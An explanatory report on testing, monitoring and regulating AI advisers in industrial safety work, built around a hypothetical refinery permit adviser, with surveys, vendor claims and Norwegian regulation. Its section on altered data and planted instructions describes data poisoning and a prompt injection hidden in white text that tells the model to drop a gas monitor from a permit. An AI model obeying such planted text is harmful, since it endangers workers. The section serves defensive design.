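| Planted instructions | The draft drops a precaution | Trial attacks | Limited permissions, rules outside the language model |
| Outage | Approvers get no advice | Automatic check every minute | Ordinary permit process |

Most of the detection methods don't depend on the AI model. Markussen and colleagues point out that software may give no alarm in a situation it wasn't trained for. A site that relies on the system to report its own mistakes may therefore discover them late.

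### From old permits to live use

The refinery can gather evidence in six stages, starting with the ones that can't hurt anyone.

The developer tests the system on last year's 10,000 permits, using only records that existed before each job. A database query can list every permit with an overdue detector nearby, so the developer can easily count how many the system missed. The developer should also test the fixed rule alone. If it catches every overdue detector, the language model is worth including only if it finds other hazards.

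**Expert review.** Engineers who didn't build the system judge a sample of drafts. They should know the plant well, since Markussen and colleagues consider insight into the process more valuable in most cases than insight into the algorithm. Two engineers should mark the same drafts separately, because their agreement shows how far to trust either one. Suppose each calls 90% of the drafts safe, and they agree on 84%. That sounds good, but two people marking at random at those rates would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

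kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The engineers' kappa was 0.11, so they need to agree on what counts as a harmful error before anyone uses their marks.

The testers check how the system handles missing and faulty inputs by deleting records, swapping the day and month in dates, freezing a sensor reading and adding a withdrawn procedure. For the welding permit, they might block the detector's test record. If the software treats the missing record as "not overdue", the score falls from 3.1% to 1.6%. That is below the 2% flag threshold, so the permit loses its flag and looks ordinary to the approver. The system passes only if the permit keeps its flag and the screen shows that the record is missing.

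These tests should be run on equipment separate from the live plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, covers AI in the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It recommends running quick, rough tests first, then more realistic ones, and moving the system to the live plant only after it has done well enough in both.

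During **silent running**, the system processes live permits, but approvers don't see its output. This shows how well it handles late records and hurried typing, and its advice can't change the outcomes used to judge it. But about nine in 300 flagged permits would lead to a gas release if nobody intervened, so an independent engineer should read each flag before work starts and step in if the danger looks real. The engineer should record each intervention so that analysts can allow for it.

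In the limited-use stage, approvers on one unit start to see the advice, perhaps only for added precautions and only on the day shift. The refinery can find out whether they notice the advice, understand it and catch errors planted as a test. A system that did well while its advice was hidden from approvers can still fail at this stage because they misread the screen.

**Wider use.** The refinery adds other units one at a time. Each has its own equipment, document names and reporting habits, so the developer should repeat the missing-data tests and run a short silent trial in each one. Another refinery should start again from its own past data.

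Markussen and colleagues say that companies must qualify the AI as part of the whole system, and that doing so may lead them to change a part other than the AI. For example, a company might find that operators can't recognise bad advice in time and that it needs an automatic shutdown instead of relying on them.

### What tests can prove

Suppose the system makes 300 recommendations and reviewers find no harmful error. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent recommendations is:

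(1 − p)ⁿ

If a test of n recommendations finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate p is the value of p that would give a 5% chance of that result. This limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. For 300 recommendations, the approximation gives 1%, and the exact calculation gives 0.99%.

| Harmful errors found | Recommendations needed | Rate is below | Time at 515 flags a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% | 7 months |
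| 1 | 473 | 1% | 11 months |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 6 years |

If 1% of recommendations were harmful, there would still be about five harmful ones a year. At 0.1%, there would be about one every two years, which seems acceptable if the result is a lost day's work but not if it is a bypassed alarm.

The limit also depends on reviewers noticing every harmful error. If they catch 60%, a clean run of 300 shows only that the rate is below about 1.7% (1% ÷ 0.6). If they catch 30%, the limit rises to about 3.3%.

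The 300 cases also have to represent the important types of job. If only six of them involved an overdue detector, six correct recommendations would be compatible with an error rate of up to 39% on such jobs. The refinery should therefore test each type separately. Errors can also cluster, since one outdated procedure could introduce an error into every draft that cites it.

If its records go back far enough, the refinery could avoid the six-year wait by running 3,000 old flagged permits through the system in a few days. But checking the drafts would take 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each, and the plant has changed since those permits were written.

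No practical number of tests could cover every case. A permit with 20 yes-or-no fields has more than a million possible combinations, and it would take about 105 years of permits to see them all, even if no two were alike. Markussen and colleagues conclude that testing can't show that software has no weaknesses, and that years of trouble-free use can't either, because an untried combination may still turn up. They also report that there is no agreed way to calculate the probability that software contains a serious weakness.

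Safety standards allow for this ignorance. Markussen and colleagues say that if a function controls a safety-critical process but wasn't built to a recognised integrity level, analysts must assume it will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. A permit adviser doesn't control a process, but a company would need a good reason to assume its adviser is more reliable than that.

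Any update weakens the evidence, because the 300 recommendations came from the old version. If the vendor changes the model every six months, each version makes only about 258 recommendations, so even a perfect record in live use can't establish that its error rate is below about 1.2%. With monthly updates, the limit is about 7%.

The usual defence is regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests after a change and look for different results. Markussen and colleagues warn that this works poorly for AI systems that can give different answers to the same input. If a model leaves out the portable monitor in 5% of its drafts, a single test run will miss the fault 95% of the time. Developers need 59 runs of the same case for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fixed rule for the monitor needs far fewer runs because it gives the same answer every time.

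### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring should cover the inputs, the flags and what happened on site. A common measure of input drift is the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each category before and after:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. Suppose the share of permits with smell reports doubles from 4% to 8%:

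PSI = 0.04 × ln(0.08 ÷ 0.04) − 0.04 × ln(0.92 ÷ 0.96) = 0.03

The index shows little change because it gives little weight to rare inputs such as smell reports, even though three of these reports multiply the odds of a release by eight in the refinery's model. The refinery should therefore also count its few most important inputs directly, and someone should check whether a jump in a count comes from a leak or from a new reporting app.

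A control chart is enough to monitor the flags. CISA's guidance suggests similar statistical checks in its example of a maintenance adviser. The refinery expects about 43 flags a month, and random variation has a standard deviation of about √43, or 6.6. Control limits set three standard deviations above and below the expected number are roughly 63 and 23, so a month with 70 flags needs an explanation. A slow rise to 47 a month would stay within the limits, so someone should also check the yearly total.

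Missed events matter most, but they are too infrequent to reveal a problem quickly. The refinery expects four releases a year from unflagged permits. If the system's recall stayed the same, random variation would still produce nine or more in about 2% of years. Nine in a year would therefore be a strong warning, but that many could take the whole year to accumulate. Meanwhile, the refinery can run 50 fixed cases through the system every week and have an engineer check a random sample of unflagged permits. It should investigate every release after an unflagged permit without waiting for a trend.

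The written reasons approvers give for overriding the system's advice are more useful than the override rate. If three approvers reject the same advice because the pump it mentions no longer exists, the refinery learns that one of its records is outdated.

CISA recommends setting thresholds for a return to non-AI systems. The refinery should choose them before launch, because after a year of use people will find reasons to keep a system they like. These are possible triggers:

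| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Software carries out any recommendation without the required approval | Switch the system off at once |
| A harmful recommendation reaches the site | Suspend that type of advice until an investigation ends |
| The system misses an overdue detector | Suspend reliance on its detector checks and use a daily list from the database |
| Maintenance data are more than an hour old | Hide the affected scores |
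| Monthly flags fall outside 23 to 63 | Investigate within a week |

A named person who isn't responsible for production should be able to withdraw the system without asking anyone.

### Vendor updates and outages

Process plants already use management of change, a formal review before anyone alters equipment or procedures. The refinery should apply the same review to a new model version, a rewritten prompt, a different search method or a new flag threshold. Renaming a database field can also matter, if it leaves the detector's test date blank.

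The refinery can't review an update it doesn't know about, so the contract should require notice of updates, a fixed version and a way to return to the old one. CISA also wants vendors to tell customers where they host their models, to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and to let operators disable AI features. Before switching, the refinery can run both versions on the same permits for a month and have an engineer study every difference. This is much quicker than judging each version from scratch, though 43 flags are too few to reveal rare errors.

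CISA recommends continuously refining models with new plant data, and Markussen and colleagues list self-adjusting models as one response to deterioration. Both approaches would help with drift, but a model that keeps changing has no stable version to test. For a permit adviser, it makes more sense to freeze the model and retrain it on a schedule, or sooner if monitoring finds a problem.

The system will also be down sometimes. CISA recommends planning how to bypass or replace a failed AI system and adding the plan to existing safety and incident procedures. For the refinery, the fallback is the ordinary permit process, with a printed list of overdue detectors. The screen should show "no assessment" during an outage, since an approver could mistake a blank for a safe permit. The refinery could also require a portable monitor for every job that day. At £200 each, monitors for the 27 permits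 on an average day would cost about £5,500, if the site has enough monitors.

A fallback works only if people can still operate it. If the refinery cut its permit staff when it introduced the AI system, the ordinary process may be too slow, and managers will feel pressure to issue permits with less checking. A practice outage on a quiet day would show whether this is a problem.

### Reporting AI incidents

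Havtil described a lack of AI incident reports in 2025, but the industry had no criteria for reporting such incidents, so the lack of reports is not evidence that AI is safe offshore. Nobody had investigated an AI incident either, which Havtil regards as a missed opportunity to learn. A clean record of 300 recommendations is informative because reviewers looked for errors in all 300. Nobody knows how many AI recommendations offshore companies followed, or how many of them anyone checked.

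Investigators may miss AI's role in some incidents. DNV's *Understanding the safety impact of AI in offshore industries* gives the example of an engineer who uses generative AI to write operating procedures for new equipment. If a procedure leaves out a valve and somebody gets hurt, the investigators may record a faulty procedure and never ask how the engineer wrote it.

The refinery can define an AI incident without waiting for national criteria. It could count any case in which wrong, missing or late AI output contributed to harm or weakened a barrier, or would have done so if nobody had caught it. Including caught errors matters because they will be far more common than accidents. For example, the refinery should log advice to bypass a working alarm even if the approver rejected it. Incident forms should include a question about whether anyone used AI to prepare the job or its documents.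 The refinery should also record the output and the model version in the log, since the vendor may replace the model before an investigation.

### Altered data and planted instructions

The easiest way to attack the permit adviser may be to change its data. An attacker who changes the detector's test date from overdue to current lowers the score to 1.6% and removes the flag without touching the AI model. The database should record who changed each date, and software can check the dates against the spikes that real tests leave in the sensor readings.

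Attackers can also alter the training records, an attack Markussen and colleagues call data poisoning. The refinery's model learns from about 20 releases a year, so an insider who deleted five would remove a quarter of that year's examples. A protected copy of the training data would let developers spot such a change before they retrain the model.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text the model should treat as information contains instructions. For example, a contractor's method statement might include, in white text on a white page, an instruction to report that gas testing is complete and leave out the monitor. A person wouldn't see the text, but the retrieval software could pass it to the language model, which has no reliable way to separate the refinery's instructions from the contractor's.

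The refinery can limit who adds documents, strip out hidden text and scan drafts for signs of tampering. It should also plant harmless instructions to test whether the language model follows them. These measures won't catch every attack, so the design should assume that some will succeed. If a rule outside the language model requires the monitor, an attacker's planted instruction can't remove the monitor from the permit, though it can still change the wording of the draft.

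The document store is also valuable to an intruder. CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers plan more targeted damage. A store that holds plant drawings, alarm settings and a current list of untested gas detectors would reveal many of the refinery's weak points, so even read-only access should be limited.

### Links to the plant and permission to act

The adviser needs readings from the plant's control network. CISA recommends that the plant push data out of that network rather than give the AI system access to it. At the refinery, a server on the control network could copy the gas readings every minute over a one-way link to a holding area on the business network, where the adviser would read them. An attacker who took over the adviser could then give bad advice but couldn't use that link to open a valve. The delay of up to a minute hardly matters for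 a permit but would be too long for an emergency shutdown.

According to CISA's guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments. An AI adviser can comply with this only if a person really makes the decision. A prompt instruction such as "never issue a permit without approval" doesn't ensure that, because the model may not follow it or a planted instruction may override it.

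The permit software should therefore enforce approval itself. The adviser's account may read records and save drafts, but not issue permits, bypass alarms or edit maintenance dates. The software should issue a permit only after the approver has logged in separately and signed that version of the draft, and any later change should cancel the signature. CISA also recommends logging the AI's activity under its own identity, so that investigators can tell whether a person or the AI took an action.

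The adviser's permissions are much easier to test than its advice. Its account has a short list of possible actions, and a tester can try every forbidden one in an afternoon. If the software blocks them all, the refinery has good evidence that the adviser can't issue a permit by itself. The refinery can repeat the test after every update.

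## What companies have deployed and what results they report

The refinery's adviser is a made-up example, but many companies already use AI in their safety work. The public evidence comes mostly from surveys, conference papers and vendors' announcements. It shows which AI tools companies use much more clearly than whether those tools prevent injuries.

### The British regulator's collection

One of the more detailed sources is *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (2025), by Chambers, Anderson and colleagues at HSE, the British regulator. It covers 247 examples of AI in use across 14 sectors. Of these, 150 came from an anonymous online survey, which ran from August to November 2024 and reached people mainly through LinkedIn. HSE staff added the other 97 from their own knowledge and industry contacts.

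Software then sorted the examples by comparing each description with a written definition of each category. It did this twice, once with broad categories and once with narrow ones. The table lists every broad category and some of the narrow ones.

| Broad category | Share | Narrow category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% | Writing safety documents | 25.1% |
| Control of plant or equipment | 21.0% | Computer vision | 10.1% |
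| Monitoring of workers and sites | 16.2% | Driver monitoring | 9.3% |
| Maintenance | 3.6% | Training material | 5.3% |
| Other | 33.2% | Incident analysis | 3.2% |

The two schemes cover the same 247 examples, so the 25.9% and the 25.1% overlap and should not be added. The results are also slightly inconsistent. The researchers define health and safety management to include writing documents, producing training material and analysing incidents. Those three uses make up 33.6% of the examples under the narrow scheme, but the broad scheme puts only 25.9% in health and safety management, so at least 19 examples must be misclassified in one scheme or the other. When the researchers checked a sample of 100, the software had sorted 84% correctly under the broad scheme and 87% under the narrow one. That is accurate enough to show that writing documents is far more common than analysing incidents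 in this collection, but the decimal places mean little.

HSE published two entries at length. One company uses GPT-4 to write safety documents and claims more than 90% accuracy. Its managers review every document, and it doesn't use the system for high-risk work. But its plans for the next three years include permits and real-time hazard detection, where a 10% error rate would matter much more. The other company uses software on its security cameras to spot traffic violations and missing protective equipment. Supervisors review what the software flags, and the company doesn't discipline anyone automatically. Its difficulties include blind spots and duplicate detections.

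Human approval is the most common theme among the reported controls. Respondents also mentioned staff training, backup protection that doesn't use AI, testing before use, audits and automatic shutdown. Chambers and colleagues list these controls without counting them, so a control on the list could be standard practice or used by two companies.

The researchers acknowledge that the sample is self-selected, and it probably leans towards satisfied users. One survey question asked how AI had helped to improve health, safety and productivity, which assumes that it had. The researchers also removed 47 entries that were duplicates, wish lists or otherwise invalid, including some submitted to criticise AI. That was reasonable for a list of uses, but it makes the list a poor source of evidence about failures. Very few of the entries come from mining and quarrying.

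### What the 2026 surveys asked

American surveys from 2026 suggest that AI use is now very wide, although the figures depend heavily on the question asked. *The Safety Shift* (2026), by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, covers 1,053 people in American industry, nearly all of them managers or senior staff, who answered a 15-minute online questionnaire in February and March. Wolters Kluwer sells safety software under the name Enablon, and the council is a non-profit organisation. Of the respondents, 20% reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, 62% moderate or limited use, 16% pilots or exploration, and 2% no use. Wolters Kluwer's *Evaluating AI adoption for EHS across US industries* (2026), published in September, breaks down the same survey's answers by industry and puts energy, chemicals, oil and gas, and manufacturing among the leading users.

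The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) surveyed nearly 1,000 people between 6 July and 2 August. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *ASSP Survey Finds AI Adoption Growing in Workplace Safety* (2026), 86% placed their organisations in an "exploratory" or a "transformative" phase of AI adoption. The 86% includes organisations that do not yet use AI, because the exploratory phase covers those only researching it, according to EHS Today's *AI Adoption Accelerating in Workplace Safety* (2026). Just 5% considered their programmes fully integrated with AI, according to NewsBreak's *Safety Leaders Build A.I. Programs Slowly as Ethics and Data Gaps Persist*.

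The barriers that respondents to the ASSP survey cited most often were limited or early-stage investment (74%), data quality (62%) and the lack of a clear owner or priority (59%). In the Wolters Kluwer survey, only 30% of respondents had digital permit-to-work systems, so an adviser like the refinery's would have no digital permits to read at most of these organisations.

The most common concern in the Wolters Kluwer survey, shared by 51% of respondents, was people relying on AI in place of their own judgement. The National Safety Council (2026) gives this figure as 65% in its press release, but in the full report 65% is the highest figure among organisations less ready for AI. More worryingly, 44% of respondents said they planned to rely partly on automation or AI to replace retiring safety staff, who are often the people best able to notice what a draft has left out.

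In a smaller survey, Evotix, a software vendor, and What Works Institute, a research firm, asked 135 safety leaders in North America and Europe about their organisations' use of AI. They found that 59% of the organisations use AI outputs for safety decisions. Within that group, 97% reported that a person reviews the output first, but only 44% said that reviewers have explicit authority to disagree and record their disagreement. The group has about 80 members, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 33% to 55%. Even at 55%, reviewers in nearly half of these organisations would lack that explicit authority.

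All these surveys measure opinions and practices. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, the most common choice for AI's main benefit was better prediction and prevention of incidents, at 30%, but this reflects what respondents believe AI can do. The Safety Mag's *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption* describes a survey of 1,008 professionals by the vendor VelocityEHS, in which 70% trusted AI insights to inform their safety decisions but far fewer could point to measurable returns.

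### Four deployments in oil and gas

**Petronas.** A JPT summary of paper SPE 221994 describes an AI platform called AIIRA (Artificial Intelligence Incident and Risk Analysis) but does not name the company. AIIRA is almost certainly the Petronas prediction model mentioned earlier, because JPT reports that both have the same purpose, started in 2019 and belong to a project-delivery division.

Its newer part, the HSE Assurance Prescription Tool, recommends which checks to make for the highest risks that the model predicts from past incidents. This lets companies update their plan for these checks as the work changes. They usually make the plan at the start of a project and review it once a year, which is too slow for a construction project that may be lifting heavy vessels in March and pressure-testing pipes in July.

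The reported result is a graph of "assurance accuracy" and "HSE risk-management efficiency" for the second quarter of 2024, after the tool's introduction. Three months is a short period, and neither measure is a count of injuries. The meaning of the accuracy result also depends on how the company defines accuracy. If a check counts as accurate when it addresses one of the model's top risks, accuracy will rise as soon as staff follow the model, even if the model is wrong.

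**Petroleum Development Oman** piloted language-processing software on management observations, which are records managers write after watching and talking to people at work. The software was used to find patterns in the text so that the company could send its safety coaches where they were most needed. According to JPT, the developers started with observations because these were the most robust data, and designed the system to accept work orders, audits and near misses later. The claimed outcome is a new set of leading indicators rather than a reduction in harm.

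A site can have more recorded observations because it is visited more often, and the coaches' visits could widen the gap. Suppose two sites are equally dangerous and each visit produces two observations. A site with 30 visits will have 60 observations, and one with 15 will have 30. If the software sends coaches to the site with more observations, their visits will produce still more, and the site will look increasingly dangerous. Dividing observations by visits would prevent this.

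**Eni**, the Italian oil company, says its Safety Presense tool searches safety databases for "weak signals" and predicts which dangerous situations are likely to recur. The company also has an app for workers to report unsafe acts and conditions, and an electronic permit system. Eni staff were on the programme of SPE's September 2026 conference to present the tool as an innovation in prevention. Eni's description of the tool gives no measured effect on injuries.

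A case study from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA (2025), describes a related app at Eni's Cyprus subsidiary in more modest terms. Staff use the app to collect weak signals and analyse them statistically, and the company responds with training or corrective action. The case study mentions partial prediction of accidents only as a possible future development. Collecting reports and acting on them may be useful without any prediction, so an evaluation of Safety Presense would need to separate the model's benefit from the app's.

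**ADNOC**, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, has a platform called HSE Cockpit.ai that combines safety and operational data from more than 230 sites. ADNOC lists "autonomous assurance" among its capabilities, which could mean anything from automatic reminders to checks that no person reviews.

ADNOC also publishes its process safety events, which are escapes of material from pipes and vessels. Tier 1 events have the most serious consequences. These are the counts that ADNOC reports:

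| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Tier 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Tier 1 events fell from ten in the first two years to three in the last two, but this does not show that AI reduced them, because a split at least that uneven would happen about 9% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. Tier 2 events rose from two to five in 2025, the year ADNOC introduced a new process safety reporting tool. The tool may have led staff to record events they would previously have missed, or there may have been more events.

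None of these four descriptions identifies who approves recommendations, although at Petroleum Development Oman people clearly still decide where the coaches go. In mining, the University of Queensland's *Artificial Intelligence for Health, Safety and Environmental Risk Management* lists work on extracting and classifying risks from safety reports, but this is a research project, not a deployment at a mine.

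### Oracle's claim of 50% fewer incidents

Vendors make bolder claims than oil companies do. In March 2026, Oracle released Advisor for Safety, which forecasts incidents on construction projects (Oracle, 2026). An Oracle director said it had reduced customers' incident rates "by up to 50% or more" and their workers' compensation costs by up to 75% in the first year.

This is a vendor's claim. A reduction of "up to 50% or more" could be 5%, 50% or 90%, and Oracle doesn't give the average. The footnote cites customers' internal documents and a 2020 report by Dodge Data & Analytics, which is too old to describe a product that became generally available in 2026. Oracle also presents the new model as an advance because customers no longer have to supply extensive data to train their own, so the results probably come from an earlier version.

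Oracle's software could plausibly reduce incidents. It uses observations, incident reports, payroll data and project schedules to forecast risk each week. Oracle says it can identify the 20% of projects that could account for 80% of a company's incidents. The software then recommends actions such as closer supervision. If the forecast is right and closer supervision prevents a quarter of the incidents on those projects, the company's total falls by 20% (0.8 × 0.25). To halve the total, it would have to prevent 62.5% of the incidents on those projects (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which seems like a lot to expect from closer supervision.

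There are several ways in which a company could see its incidents halve even if the software did nothing.

#### Regression to the mean

Projects with unusually many incidents in one year tend to have fewer the next, because part of the first year's total was bad luck. Suppose a contractor has 100 equally dangerous projects, each with an average of four incidents a year. Chance alone will give some projects one incident and others eight. The worst 20 projects will have about seven each. If the contractor then supervises these 20 more closely, they will have about four each the next year, a fall of 43%, even if the supervision has no effect.

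Real projects aren't equally dangerous, so the effect is usually smaller. If half of the variation in the counts reflects real differences in danger, the worst 20 projects will average 8.4 incidents in the first year and 6.2 in the second, a fall of 26%. A product that directs attention to the projects with the worst recent records will therefore appear to work on those projects whether or not it does. Similarly, a company that buys safety software after an unusually bad year can mistakenly credit the software with a company-wide fall in incidents that would have happened anyway.

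#### Changes in reporting

Oracle released a new tool for recording observations alongside Advisor for Safety. Like the refinery's reporting app, it could change the number of reports without changing the number of incidents. If ten incidents happen each year, and workers report eight before the company adopts the software but only six afterwards because they fear putting their project on the high-risk list, the company will record a 25% drop even though just as many incidents happened.

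Better reporting can also hide a real improvement. If actual incidents fall from 10 to 8 but the share that workers report rises from 60% to 90%, recorded incidents rise from 6 to 7.2. A company that judged the software by its recorded incident rate might then cancel it.

#### Other safety programmes

Companies rarely buy safety software without making other changes, which may include hiring supervisors, replacing a contractor or retraining crews. Such changes can reduce injuries substantially without the software. Eni (2016) announced that its injuries had fallen by 40% in 2015, and credited the commitment and professionalism of its staff and contractors and a culture of safety. If Eni had installed a predictive model at the beginning of that year, the vendor could have advertised the 40% reduction as the model's result. Eni (2013) had already announced that its accident rate had halved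 in four years.

Extra supervision is a particular problem for Oracle's claim because the software also recommends it. If a customer doubles its supervisors and sends them where the software suggests, the result reflects both the added supervisors and the software's choice of where to send them. A fair comparison would give another group of projects the same number of extra supervisors but let managers decide where to send them.

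#### The choice of successful customers

Suppose 20 customers each expect ten incidents a year and the software has no effect. Each customer has about an 8% chance of seeing its incidents fall by at least half, but the chance that this happens to at least one of the 20 is about 83%, so the vendor will probably have a success story to publish. The phrase "up to" is a sign of this kind of selection because it describes the best result.

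Companies can select favorable figures even more easily from compensation costs, because one serious claim can cost more than all the others combined. If a company has nine claims of $10,000 and one of $300,000 in one year, then ten claims of $10,000 the next, its costs fall 74%, from $390,000 to $100,000, although the number of claims is the same. First-year figures can also look too low because some claims take years to settle.

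Oracle's claim could still be true, and the software may well prevent some injuries. But testing the claim requires a comparison group, and neither Oracle's announcement nor the four oil companies' accounts report one. They also cite no independent evaluation of the effect on injuries. A company may have done such an evaluation and kept it private. If so, publishing it would be useful, even if the effect was small.

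### Time, hazards, actions and harm

Part of the confusion comes from treating different benefits as if they were the same. For the welding permit, they would look like this:

| Result | Welding example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | The approver finishes the permit sooner | Nobody counts the time spent correcting drafts |
| Hazard found | The gas detector fails its test | The count includes duplicates and false alarms |
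| Action completed | A technician replaces the detector | Someone closes the task on screen without doing the work |
| Harm avoided | Fewer gas releases and burns than there would have been | Luck, reporting and other programmes affect the count |

Of the reported results, time savings are the easiest to believe. In a white paper, ASSP (2026) reports that members save significant time on reports, policies and training materials. *Using Artificial Intelligence To Improve HSE Performance on an Offshore Drilling Rig*, published in JPT, describes AI-generated dashboards that were partly meant to save reporting and evaluation time. If the refinery saved ten minutes on each of its 10,000 permits, it would gain 1,667 hours a year. Whether this would improve safety depends on how the refinery used the hours. Approvers could use them to walk round the plant, or managers could cut a post instead.

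Hazards found and actions completed are more direct measures of safety, and a company can check each one. If the AI system recommends testing 50 overdue detectors and five fail, the refinery knows without a comparison group that it has found five broken barriers. It still needs a comparison group to show that the AI system found them sooner than an ordinary list of overdue tests would have.

In the survey by Evotix and What Works Institute, only 28% of respondents said that most of their safety indicators measure effectiveness or the reliability of controls rather than count activities. A company that only counts inspections can report whether AI helped it do more of them, but not whether AI made them more effective.

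AI can also cause harm, which a count of its successes would leave out. DeMarco's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* describes a survey by the company TRADESAFE in which more than a third of workers had found errors in AI-generated safety documents and 20% said they had witnessed an adverse outcome linked to such errors. This is weak evidence, since it depends on workers correctly identifying both the error and its effect, but it is still a reason to measure all injuries at a site, not only those the software was supposed to prevent.

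### A staggered rollout

A company with many sites can measure how much harm the software prevents by installing it in random order and comparing the sites that have it with those still waiting. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Every site eventually gets the software, and few companies could install it everywhere on the same day anyway.

Suppose a company has 24 sites with 1,000 workers each. It divides them at random into four groups of six, and one group starts every six months:

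| | Months 1–6 | 7–12 | 13–18 | 19–24 | 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Without | With | With | With | With |
| Group B | Without | Without | With | With | With |
| Group C | Without | Without | Without | With | With |
| Group D | Without | Without | Without | Without | With |

Random order matters because managers would otherwise tend to start with sites that had just had a bad year, and regression to the mean would make the software look effective.

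Suppose recordable injuries in Group A fall from 30 in the first six months to 21 in the next, a drop of 30%. Over the same period, injuries in the other three groups fall from 90 to 81, a drop of 10%, perhaps because of a new training course. The estimated effect of the software is:

(21 ÷ 30) ÷ (81 ÷ 90) = 0.78

This is a reduction of 22%, not 30%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% fewer injuries to 47% more, so a single step proves very little. The full analysis uses all five periods:

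log(expected injuries) = site + period + β × software + log(hours worked)

The site term accounts for some sites being more dangerous than others, and the period term accounts for changes that affect every site at once. "Software" is 1 if the site has the system and 0 if it doesn't. The injury rate with the software is e^β times the rate without it, so a β of −0.22 would mean a 20% reduction.

If each site has an injury rate of 1.0 per 100 workers a year and the counts vary only by chance, a trial of this size would detect a 50% reduction in injuries about 97% of the time, but a 20% reduction only about 30% of the time. To detect the 20% reduction 80% of the time, the company would need roughly four times as many sites. Real sites vary by more than chance, so the true figures would be somewhat worse. Still, if the software halved injuries at typical customers, a large company could demonstrate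 it in two and a half years while installing the software.

Safer companies have more difficulty detecting a reduction in injuries. Eni's accident rate in 2013 was below 0.5 per million hours worked, less than a tenth of a rate of 1.0 per 100 workers (5 per million hours). With a tenth as many injuries, the same trial would miss a 50% reduction about three times in four.

The choice of outcome therefore matters as much as the number of sites. If the 24 sites were refineries with 20 gas releases a year each, and the software prevented 36% of those releases, as in the earlier calculation for the permit adviser, the trial would detect the effect more than 95% of the time. But if each refinery had one fire every five years, the company would expect only about 12 fires during the whole trial, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The company's best option would be to measure releases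 instead.

The company should count releases from gas detector readings rather than workers' reports wherever possible. It should define a release before the trial begins and use the same definition at every site. The waiting sites should get any new training, reporting app or extra supervisors at the same time as the others. The company should also record where contractors work, because those who move between sites may carry habits from one group to another, which would make the software look less effective than it is.

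Someone who doesn't work for the vendor or report to the project's sponsor should do the analysis and publish the result for all 24 sites. The plan should also include a rule for stopping early, since a harmful system would otherwise spread to six more sites every six months.

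## What regulators and industry bodies require

Few companies will run a trial like that, and safety law doesn't generally require one. The law does require the refinery to control the risks of the weld, including any that the AI system adds.

Most of this law is technology-neutral, meaning it requires a result, such as a safe workplace, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. The company's duty to prevent fires therefore covers a decision to start welding near hydrocarbons, whether a person or an AI suggested it. The company must also control risks that the AI creates, for example by leaving the gas monitor off a permit. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, under which most duties depend on what an AI system is for.

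### Norway's letter on AI

Havtil explained how this works in a letter to operators, rig owners and onshore plants in Norway on 21 May 2025. Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) goes through the existing regulations and gives examples of how each might apply to AI, without adding new rules. The examples are guidance, unlike the regulations, which are binding. The last column below applies the regulations to the welding permit.

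| Subject | What Havtil expects | At the refinery |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | AI-informed decisions have the necessary quality, and people can follow up their assumptions | The permit states that the advice assumes the pump is running |
| Documentation | The company keeps records of data, training, testing and validation, even for a system it bought | The vendor's test results are on file for inspectors |
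| Barriers | AI in a barrier meets the same requirements for reliability and independence as other equipment | The gas alarm works without the adviser |
| Testing | Criteria cover normal operation, faults and accidents | Tests include a gas release and a dead sensor |
| Display | Users can easily understand the limits and uncertainty of the output | The screen shows "3 in 100" and "no gas reading today" |
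| Training | Users of AI get training and drills | Approvers practise on permits with wrong advice |
| Participation | Workers and their representatives take part in every phase | Welders comment before the refinery buys the system |

Havtil does not quantify the quality it requires, so the refinery has to set its own limit on harmful errors and justify it. That limit largely determines how long the testing lasts.

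The rule on independence leaves less room for judgement. Fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems must be able to work independently of other systems, even when AI is added. The AI adviser can read the gas detector's signal, but the detector must still sound its alarm if the adviser crashes.

Havtil also applies the maintenance rules to AI systems and their data. A database that still lists a pump the refinery removed last year therefore has a maintenance fault, like a worn seal, and someone should be responsible for finding it. The company needs enough competent people to monitor the system, which could be difficult if it bought the system to reduce staffing.

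The Norwegian rules require companies to choose solutions that reduce uncertainty when they know too little about a solution's effects on safety. Havtil says that AI technology is in many cases not sufficiently documented and reliable, and that the precautionary principle must therefore apply. For the welding permit, this favours using the fixed rule instead of the language model wherever the rule is adequate.

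### The orders on automated drilling

Havtil applied one of these rules in December 2025, when it audited Vår Energi, a Norwegian oil company that was introducing several systems to automate drilling. Vår Energi regarded two of them, NOVOS and DrillTronics, as proven because the industry had used them since 2017. According to Havtil's audit report, the company relied on the vendors' own assessments and good experience elsewhere, and concluded that it didn't need to qualify the technology itself.

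Vår Energi accepted that three other technologies needed qualification, but it had no process for this and used its ordinary management-of-change procedure. Havtil found that the procedure wasn't suited to setting criteria for a single technology or for several working together. The company showed auditors general goals but no concrete criteria covering people, organisation and equipment. It said it followed a DNV recommended practice but couldn't produce the criteria that practice describes. Its risk assessments also didn't clearly address major-accident risk. The company expected drilling staff to monitor the systems and intervene, an assumption Havtil has criticised elsewhere.

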